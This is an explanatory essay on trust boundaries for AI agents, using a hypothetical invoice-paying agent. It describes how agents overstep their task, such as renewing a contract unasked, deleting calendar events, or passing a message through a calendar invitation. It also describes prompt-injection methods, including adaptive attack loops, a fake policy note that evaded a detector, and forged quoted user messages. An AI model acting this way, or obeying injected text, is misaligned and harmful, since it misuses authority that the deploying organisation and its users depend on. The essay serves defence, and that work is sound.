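# Trust boundaries in production systems where AI agents act without continuous human supervision

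## Agents, authority and trust boundaries

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, so that the model's output causes actions such as sending a message, changing a file or paying a bill. If a chatbot writes a bad payment instruction, somebody still has to act on it before any money moves, whereas an agent may carry it out a second later. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public consultation by the US standards institute, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model combined with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. NIST adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

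Organisations give agents access to mailboxes, code and bank accounts because the agents would be of little use without it. Agents can misuse that access because of an attack or a simple misunderstanding. Security engineers describe the problem in terms of trust boundaries, which are the points where data, commands or control pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. Most of this vocabulary is decades older than language models, and most of it still applies.

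### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and returns text, and on its own it changes nothing in the outside world. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads (its context), runs the actions the model requests and may apply approval rules. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for corporate security chiefs, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. The surrounding environment has to provide that isolation.

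Tools are the functions the harness can call, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a supplier or submitting a payment. Many organisations connect them through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and other applications. Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that make those applications accept the calls. Memory is stored material that the harness puts back into the context later, so a sentence stored on Monday can affect what the agent does on Friday.

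One example in OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes a company's invoices, needs all of these parts. It reads each invoice and the related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when some information is missing.

### From request to effect

Suppose a clerk asks this agent to process the week's approved invoices. In the arrangement OpenAI recommends, the request first becomes a task, represented by a token that ties the work to the clerk and the running copy of the agent. The token can also carry the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action.

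The harness then gathers the context: standing instructions, the invoice, the purchase order and perhaps notes from memory. The model reads the context and returns a request for a tool call, such as a payment with the supplier, amount and account number filled in. The harness compares the call with the scope of the task and sends it to the payment service with the credential attached, which should stay out of the text the model reads. The payment service checks the credential and applies its own rules, such as a limit on the amount. If the call passes, the service makes the payment, the harness adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next step.

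A cruder deployment might give the harness one permanent key to the payment service instead of a task token. Nobody would notice the difference on an ordinary day. But the key carries no record of what the clerk asked for, so the payment service can check a payment only against its own general limits.

### The subscription renewal

The agent then finds that a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, so it tries to renew it. The supplier may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one. OpenAI concludes that the renewal falls outside the agent's task even if every component involved permits the payment.

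This hypothetical case involves no attacker. A model that nobody has compromised can still do things that damage security, and NIST lists such behaviour as a risk separate from attacks and hidden backdoors.

OpenAI compares how an agent, an employee and a conventional program doing the same work would handle a renewal. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and takes it to someone who can approve it. The program stops because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may treat the renewal as a step towards finishing its task and try to pay.

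Rules for employees can set out who may approve what without covering every case, because employees are expected to notice when a case is unusual. Rules for conventional software don't need to allow for judgment, because developers fix the software's path in advance and it halts if it leaves that path. An agent chooses its own path, as a person would, but acts at the speed of software, and it may neither notice an unusual case nor halt automatically.

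The employee OpenAI describes is an ideal one, and real clerks do renew things without asking. But a company can question a clerk and hold her to account, whereas the person or organisation that deployed an agent has to answer for its renewals. Testing also helps less with agents than with ordinary software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, points out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably rules out an agent with access to the payment system.

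*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's consultation that the established principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they carry limited weight as evidence, but they match what the invoice case suggests.

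### Principals and authority

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the "unit of accountability" in a system. Anderson uses the term more broadly in his textbook *Security Engineering*, where principals include people, roles, laptops, smartcards and communication channels, as well as compound principals such as Bob acting for Alice in her absence.

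Compound principals matter for agents because the principal behind a payment request could be the clerk, the agent, or the agent acting for the clerk, and each reading supports a different rule. Anderson points out the same ambiguity in the stock phrase "Alice authenticates herself to Bob", which doesn't specify whether Alice acted or someone borrowed her card. OpenAI advises giving the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, and recording on whose behalf it is working.

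A principal's authority is the set of effects it can actually bring about, whether or not anyone meant to permit them. Ideally, its authority matches its authorization. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline decides that its reservation staff may make and cancel bookings but not print passenger lists, and the computer enforces that decision. A police request for a list therefore has to go to the right level of management. The invoice agent has the authority to renew the subscription, because the renewal will go through, but it has no authorization to do so.

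Authority is also harder to determine from a list of permissions than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user named O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. An invoice agent that may pay only approved suppliers, but may also edit the list of approved suppliers, can in effect pay anyone.

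### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, calling a component trusted is closer to a warning than to the praise it would be in everyday speech. Anderson uses definitions from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, someone sees an NSA employee in an airport toilet selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is plainly not trustworthy.

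Whether a component is trusted depends on the system's design, and one can find out by asking what would happen if the component did the worst thing it could. Judging whether it is trustworthy requires evidence. No one can show that a language model won't fail, so a workable standard is good reason to expect the component to behave well.

In the subscription example, suppose the only thing preventing the agent from signing a new contract is a sentence in its instructions telling it never to sign one. The company is then trusting the model with its contracts, even if nobody there would describe it that way, because a contract will exist if the model's output doesn't follow the instruction. If instead the payment service rejects any payment without a matching purchase order, and the agent cannot create purchase orders, the company no longer trusts the model on this point, even though the model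 is as reliable as it was before.

Operators can narrow the gap in two ways, by gathering better evidence about the component or by making less depend on it. Such evidence is hard to get for models. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, agents may behave differently while being evaluated, and language models often give plausible wrong answers where their knowledge runs out. A thousand correctly paid invoices are some evidence that an agent is reliable, but most of them are ordinary, so they reveal little about how it would handle an invoice crafted by an attacker.

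Relying less on the model also has drawbacks. The company must instead trust the payment service and whoever can create purchase orders, and the rule will sometimes block a legitimate payment. In return, the company gets a short, fixed rule that people can inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small, simple protection mechanisms for much the same reason: flaws in these mechanisms do not show up in normal use, so somebody has to find them by inspection.

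### Prompt injection

Trust boundaries existed long before agents. A web form that accepts input from strangers is one, and so is the point where a program gains an administrator's powers. Developers usually check whatever crosses the boundary. A conventional invoice program reads the supplier from one field and the amount from another, and it doesn't treat text in the comments field as instructions.

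A language model has no such fields. It receives the clerk's instructions and the supplier's invoice as parts of one text, and according to OpenAI, retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect if the text is in content that the agent fetches. The Australian Centre and its partners give the example of phishing e-mails that covertly target the agent monitoring a mailbox and instruct it to download malware. Web search creates a similar risk because it brings pages written by strangers into the model's context. Security researchers call an agent a confused deputy when such text gets it to use access that whoever wrote the text lacks.

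In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI considers telling the model to ignore such instructions a weak defence. In its design, the repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can only propose fixes. The injected instruction may still make the agent waste hours or propose something harmful, but the agent cannot merge its proposal into the product.

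### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 come up often in work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, which is close to what people now call limiting the blast radius. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege.

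"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines complete mediation as the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The rule requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper advises skepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe this problem in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up. An attacker who has taken over one of the agent's add-on components can then reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request.

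Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the subscription renewal shows why applying least privilege and complete mediation mechanically is not enough. Least privilege assumes that someone can say what the job requires. Processing invoices requires access to the payment service, and that access is also enough to renew the subscription. Complete mediation ensures that the payment service checks the renewal, but the renewal passes if the check covers only the supplier and the amount. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to the particular task and require independent approval for any new commitment. This works only if someone decides in advance what counts as a new commitment and expresses it in a form that software outside the model can test.

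### The boundaries around the invoice agent

Five boundaries surround the invoice agent.

- Incoming content: invoices, e-mails and attachments come from people outside the company, and their words enter the same context as the clerk's request.
- Tools: calls go out and results come back, and a result can contain instructions to the model. The tool itself may also change. A connector that could only read records last month may be able to alter them after an update.
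- Credentials: a valid token gets a request through the payment service's identity check, whether the clerk's wishes, a model's mistake or an attacker's text lie behind it. A thief who copies the token can bypass the agent entirely.
- Other agents: the Australian Centre and its partners imagine a procurement agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to accept without checking. If the invoice agent takes "approved" from such an agent at face value, an error or a compromise on the procurement side becomes a payment.
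- The people who rely on its reports: a finance manager may read that the agent has paid all approved invoices and kept the company's subscriptions current, and may not realise that the second half of the sentence describes a new contract. OpenAI recommends keeping a record that links the person who started the task to the agent, the action and its effect, so that the manager has something to check the report against.

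## Attacks on the model and attacks on trust in the agent

Someone who wants to steal from the company could attack any of the five boundaries around the invoice agent, and only some of those attacks involve fooling the model. An attack on the model changes, extracts or defeats what the model has learned. An attack on trust uses the agent's authority, or the trust that people and other systems place in it, for the attacker's ends. Indirect prompt injection, probably the most discussed attack on agents, fits both definitions.

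### Two tests

One way to find out what an attack depends on is to ask whether a perfectly robust model would have stopped it. Such a model contains no planted behaviour, refuses whatever its developer wants it to refuse, and never mistakes an outsider's text for an instruction from the people it works for. It may still act on a false statement that looks exactly like a true one.

The other question is whether the harm would still have happened with the same model and the same attacker if the agent had lacked the tools and credentials that the attack used.

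| Attack on the invoice agent | Would a perfectly robust model have stopped the attack? | Would removing the agent's authority have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: a user talks the model into writing forbidden text, such as malware | Yes | No, because the text is the harm |
| Poisoned training data: a planted phrase makes the model pay a chosen account | Yes | Yes for the payment, no for false statements in the agent's reports |
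| Hidden instructions: text in an invoice directs the agent to change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen token: a thief copies the agent's token and calls the payment service directly | No, because the model takes no part | Yes |
| Forged message: an impostor posing as the procurement agent marks an invoice "approved" | Only if something in the context gives the forgery away | Yes |

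People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. If a clerk jailbreaks an invoice agent to get malware, the clerk has the malware whether or not the agent is allowed to pay bills.

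A model can get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

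Poisoning training data is clearly an attack on the model, because the hidden behaviour it plants, called a backdoor, is in the model itself. A model with a backdoor can't pay anyone if it has no access to the payment service, but it can still write a false report that leads the finance manager to make the payment.

The forged message is the hardest row to fill in. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, recounts a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an impostor used a changed display name in a different channel to take over the agent's identity and governance structure. A model that receives only a display name has no better evidence of who sent a message. If the harness also supplied a verified account identifier, a robust model could notice the mismatch, but much of the credit would then belong to the harness.

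Indirect prompt injection clearly meets both tests. It defeats the model's learned behavior of taking instructions from the user, then does its damage through the agent's authority. The distinction therefore works better as a pair of questions than as a classification. An engineer who calls the incident a model failure and one who blames excessive authority are both right. They disagree about whether the model's developer or the company that deployed the agent should fix it.

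No company can get a perfectly robust model, but it can take payment authority away from an agent immediately. Removing all of an invoice agent's payment authority would limit its usefulness, so the realistic remedy is to remove only the authority that the attack needed, such as the ability to pay unverified accounts.

### The argument against relying on the model

Many security researchers go further and hold that defence cannot rest on the model at all. Their argument has three premises:

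1. Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel.
2. No known defence separates the two reliably against an attacker who adapts to it.
3. Whatever the model outputs, the effects cannot exceed the agent's authority.

If all three hold, an operator should assume that some of the model's requests will serve an attacker, and should secure the system by limiting the agent's authority.

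The first premise is the least controversial. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to the NIST consultation, traces the problem to the basic design of digital computers. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and many attacks work by getting a machine to run data as a program. Language models separate the two even less clearly, because even text the agent produces while working can become the next prompt. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST, concedes that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

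But a shared channel doesn't prove that separation is impossible. Conventional computers also use a shared channel, and web developers learned to keep a visitor's input separate from the commands they send to a database. If someone found an equally dependable method for language models, the first premise would still be true, but the conclusion would be much weaker.

Even that method might not be enough. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks in which false data leads an agent to take unintended actions. They found such vulnerabilities in real products. An attacker could cause arbitrary clicks in web agents, including Claude in Chrome, and run their own code in coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a wrong account number in the account number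 field, which would remain even if a filter removed every instruction from the invoice.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the best-known test of that premise is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by a team that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tried to break 12 published defences. Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. The paper objects to this method because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until something works.

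The attacks by Nasr and colleagues follow the same loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this loop with gradient methods, which use the target model's internal calculations to choose better wording; with reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its successes; and with a search in which a language model keeps rewriting earlier attempts. They also held a contest for human attackers.

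| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
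| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Passed the check every time, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
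| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and looks for matching tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks on the fixed lists, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%.

The successful texts help to explain the gap. One that got past the Protect AI detector was written as a note about company policy, saying that staff log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. It looks like an attack only to a reader who knows that no such policy exists. The attack on MELON exploited the second run, in which the agent only summarises what its tools returned. The attacker added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the malicious part, so the two runs no longer matched.

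More than 500 people took part in the human contest, for $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers compared the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%, with a challenge counted as beaten if any one of the several hundred people beat it. This favors the humans, but it is a fair model of the internet, where a defender has to worry about the most skilled attacker.

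The results are limited evidence for the second premise. RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, so only ten of the 12 defences bear on injection. The researchers deliberately gave attackers ample computing power, and in the detector tests they fed the detector's confidence score back to the attacker, which a criminal would seldom get. They also tested the defences mostly in isolation, although they report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors. And the study can't rule out that some other defence would work. It does show that a near-zero rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security.

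### When the attacker forges the context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better separation of instructions from data wouldn't solve prompt injection even in principle. For example, an e-mail might ask for a travel refund and add that the department head has approved it. The agent can't tell whether the approval is real, and if it ignores all such claims, it will ignore the true ones too.

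Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it occurs. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from information to actions. In their account, a prompt injection gives the agent false information about one of these factors, chosen so that the harmful action would be appropriate if the information were true.

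In their formal argument, the agent's observations consist of evidence it has verified and claims it hasn't. Two possible states of the world produce identical observations. In one, the supplier really has changed banks. In the other, a fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox and written the same e-mail. The agent can't tell these states apart, so it must change the account details with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore assists the fraudster with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to one, so reducing either increases the other.

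The proof is sound but conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't establish that such a pair of states always exists, which depends on what the agent can verify. If the company calls the supplier on a number it already had on file, the two states no longer look the same. They also argue informally that attackers can invent false contexts endlessly, while each method of verification covers only some of them. I suspect most readers will find this plausible, but it isn't proved, so the "may" in the title is warranted.

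The proof is not specific to language models either. The same trade-off applies to a human clerk who receives the same e-mail and to a fixed rule in the payment service. A rule outside the model has an advantage only when it uses evidence that the attacker can't write, such as a list of verified accounts.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an e-mail assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so sending any reply was a mistake. Their unoptimised e-mails induced Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send one in 0.67% of cases. They then gave an attacking model the assistant's standing instructions and up to 15 rounds of feedback in each of three parallel attempts per scenario, and the success rate over 150 scenarios rose to 96.7%. The attacks usually forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted e-mail thread. In its written reasoning, the assistant had correctly flagged the original e-mail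 as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words. The best of these e-mails also worked unchanged in 63.3% to 92.6% of attempts against three models from OpenAI and Google.

Detectors helped little. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business e-mails that differed in one clause, so that one e-mail in each pair claimed an authorization the user had never given. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. Under the summary-only request, a Llama model sent unauthorized replies to 54.0% of the e-mails that claimed authority, while a version of it trained against injections did so for 88.2%.

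Clear instructions from the user did help. In a separate test without an attacker, a colleague asked the agent to do a permitted internal task and also to send an outsider an e-mail that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the e-mail in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

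### What the system cards report

The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from the documents that AI developers publish with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a contest, across 28 scenarios. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The lowest 15-attempt rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, on rivals' public services, so they warrant some caution.

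Nasr and colleagues warned against relying on a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic cites their paper in explaining why it also tests against attackers that adapt. In the coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), breaking 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. An additional safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

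Both ways of counting are correct, but they are useful in different situations. The rate per attempt matters to a company that receives an occasional hostile invoice. The rate per scenario matters more to a company facing a persistent attacker who can send invoices all year, since the attacker may need only one success. An attacker could also target many companies once each. If the same text reached 10,000 agents, each at a different company, and succeeded against 0.2% of them, 20 companies would be affected.

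The coding attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases, which is much closer to what Nasr and colleagues asked for. It broke 1 of 14 scenarios with Opus 5, compared with 7 for the previous model, Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning and 9 without. For agents that browse the web, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never go away completely.

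These are large improvements, and the 2025 results no longer describe the best current models. But a 0% result applies only to the test that produced it. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 had a 0% success rate in coding across 200 attempts, while on a graphical interface without safeguards they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In the July card, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in up to 38 of 40 coding scenarios. It seems more likely that the attackers had improved than that the model had become so much worse, although the figures alone aren't enough to be sure.

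Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for automated attackers, but humans did better than automated search in the 2025 contest, and Anthropic was still setting up its public bounty programme for attacks on Opus 5 when it published the card. Tests built around hidden commands may also miss attacks that rely on false claims of permission, such as the forged e-mail threads that fooled Sonnet 4.6.

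The second premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its defenders often state. Attacks on the best models no longer succeed almost every time, at least in the developers' own tests. But a defence that fails once in several hundred attempts isn't reliable enough for a payment system, and nobody has shown that the remaining failures are harmless.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

How much these attacks matter today depends on how many people are attempting them. Anthropic's March 2026 reply to NIST bases its description of prompt injection and related threats on the company's research and simulated attacks, "rather than observed incidents". The company judges that most criminals still make more money from phishing and ransomware, but expects that to change as companies give agents access to more valuable things.

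Other evidence is easy to over-read. OWASP, a non-profit security group, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications, but that ranking isn't a count of attacks. Choi and colleagues found vulnerabilities in commercial agents, which proves that attacks are possible, but this evidence comes from researchers, not victims. Li and colleagues mention several documented security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to people's files and messages. One of the recorded vulnerabilities let an attacker take over the local agent with a single click from the user, without involving the model's behaviour.

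The invoice agent would need protection even if attacks were rare. Its attackers would be ordinary invoice fraudsters, who already write convincing e-mails to clerks and would only need to adjust the wording.

### One boundary for injections and backdoors

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of authority. It is useful because the operator no longer has to know why the model made a request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) illustrates this with a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The request might come from a model that has read a malicious document, or from a model whose training planted a backdoor that a certain phrase triggers. In both cases, the same tool call with the same account number reaches the boundary.

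A check at that point compares the account with a list that the operator drew up in advance, and refuses the call because the attacker's account isn't on it. The check doesn't depend on why the model made the request, so it doesn't require finding a backdoor in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which remains an unsolved research problem. Later sections cover this kind of per-call authorization.

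Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, demonstrated the refusal with simulated payments and a fixed malicious call in place of the compromised model. The result therefore had to be the same for an injection and a backdoor. The design doesn't depend on the cause of the malicious call, so this isn't a flaw, but the experiment adds little to the reasoning.

The design works only if no part of the list comes from the model's output, directly or indirectly, including when somebody first writes the policy. An invoice agent that can edit its own list of approved suppliers does not meet this condition.

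The cause matters again when the company cleans up. After an injection, staff can remove the malicious invoice, check the agent's memory for traces of it and keep using the same model. If they discover a backdoor, they need a different model and have reason to doubt the old one's past work.

A boundary that ignores causes also lets through every harmful call that its rules permit. Unless a rule covers duplicates, it will allow a duplicate payment to a genuine supplier, whether an injection, a backdoor or a simple mistake produced it. Operators can also misjudge how much authority an agent has, for instance by deciding that it can't send messages and overlooking its access to a calendar. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic gives the example of an agent without e-mail access that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

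## Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

When an invoice agent pays a fraudster, it uses its own valid access, so the payment service detects nothing wrong. Operating systems had the same problem in the 1970s, with programs that couldn't interpret English. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing records because of a file name a user typed.

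### The compiler and the billing file

Anyone who used Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing file.

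A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant harm, but the result would have been the same either way.

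The obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to put output there. It couldn't refuse names in SYSX, because the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody granted the license. To notice this in time, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

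Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its license, but no way to tell the operating system which to apply. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify this, so a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the command didn't extend easily to resources other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

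### Ambient authority

A program uses ambient authority when it only has to name a resource and an operation, and the system applies whatever permission the program holds. Access lists, which record who may do what to each resource, work this way. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and correctly found that it was. The user had given the compiler only the file's name, which carries no permission. When the compiler used that name, the system applied the compiler's permission instead of the user's, although nobody had decided that it should.

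Least privilege alone wouldn't have solved this. A license covering only the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file as the destination for debugging output.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. The term does not refer here to what a model can do. The compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user gives the compiler another for the output file. The compiler uses the user's token whenever it writes debugging output, so that output can go only to a file the user is allowed to write to. A user without a token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

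Many services that agents use rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one application act on a user's account at another without learning the password. OAuth also uses tokens, but a typical one falls short of Hardy's remedy because it grants a kind of operation, such as making transfers, and leaves the agent to fill in the account and the amount. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that the server can't distinguish one action taken with such a token from any other that the token permits.

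### Orders in ordinary language

In Hardy's compiler, one part of the code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output. The programmers knew which authority each part should use and lacked only a way to express it. An agent's code has no such division. The model selects which text to act on at each step, and it may attribute a request to the wrong source.

The harmful instruction also comes from a different source. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also named the billing file. With the invoice agent, the clerk starts the work, but a stranger writes the text that misdirects the agent. This difference affects which remedy works. Limiting the compiler to its user's permissions when it wrote debugging output would have protected the billing records, but limiting the agent to the clerk's permissions wouldn't stop a fraudulent payment, because the clerk has permission to pay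 invoices.

Capability tokens can still help if the harness creates them before the model reads anything hostile. Suppose the harness issues one token per approved invoice, each valid for a single payment of a fixed amount to a fixed account. Text hidden in an invoice then can't redirect a supplier's token to a fraudster's account. If the agent holds broader tokens, though, the same text may cause the model to pick the wrong one.

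*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. Its harness uses a prediction of what the task will need to limit the agent's authority before any repository text or tool output is available, so an instruction hidden in the code cannot influence the limit. Predictions can be wrong, however, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that the authority estimated for a task can be too narrow as well as too broad.

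### Tool, values and task

People often confuse three questions about an agent's permissions. The first is whether the agent may use a tool at all, which depends on tool exposure, the set of tools the developer makes available to it. The second is whether it may make a particular call with specific values, such as an account and an amount, which is checked by per-call authorization. The third is whether the call belongs to the task someone gave the agent.

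| Call by the invoice agent | May it use the tool? | May it make this call with these values? | Does the call belong to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice to the supplier's verified account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay the same invoice to a fraudster's account | Yes | No | No |
| Renew the document-signing subscription with an approved supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay an approved invoice from a new supplier whose account nobody has listed yet | Yes | No | Yes |

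Limiting which tools are exposed to an agent can't distinguish between these four calls, because they all use the payment tool. Such limits are still useful because models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

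Per-call authorization catches the fraudster's account but lets the renewal through. It also blocks the payment to the new supplier, which the clerk would consider a mistake. Sharma and colleagues use a spending cap to show that a permitted value can still be wrong for the task. If a company limits an agent to $500 per transaction and the user says "pay $100", the agent has no authority to pay $499, even though that is under the cap.

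*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting and the agent deletes existing events to make room. The system it presents lets the user grant very specific permissions, such as reading one month's events or creating events on a single day, and blocks everything else. It would prevent the deletions if the user had not given the agent permission to change existing events. But Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that access control can ensure only that an agent's action is permitted, not that it is correct.

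*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also applies least privilege to how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. A payment tool that returns only "paid" reveals less to a misdirected agent than one that returns the supplier's full bank record.

### An audit of three toolkits

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited how some software for building agents handles these checks by default. The audit covered two agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code and examined only whether the software applies a fixed rule after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. The rule had to check the call's actual values against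 a policy and refuse the call if the check failed.

All three limit which tools an agent can use, and none of them checks the values by default.

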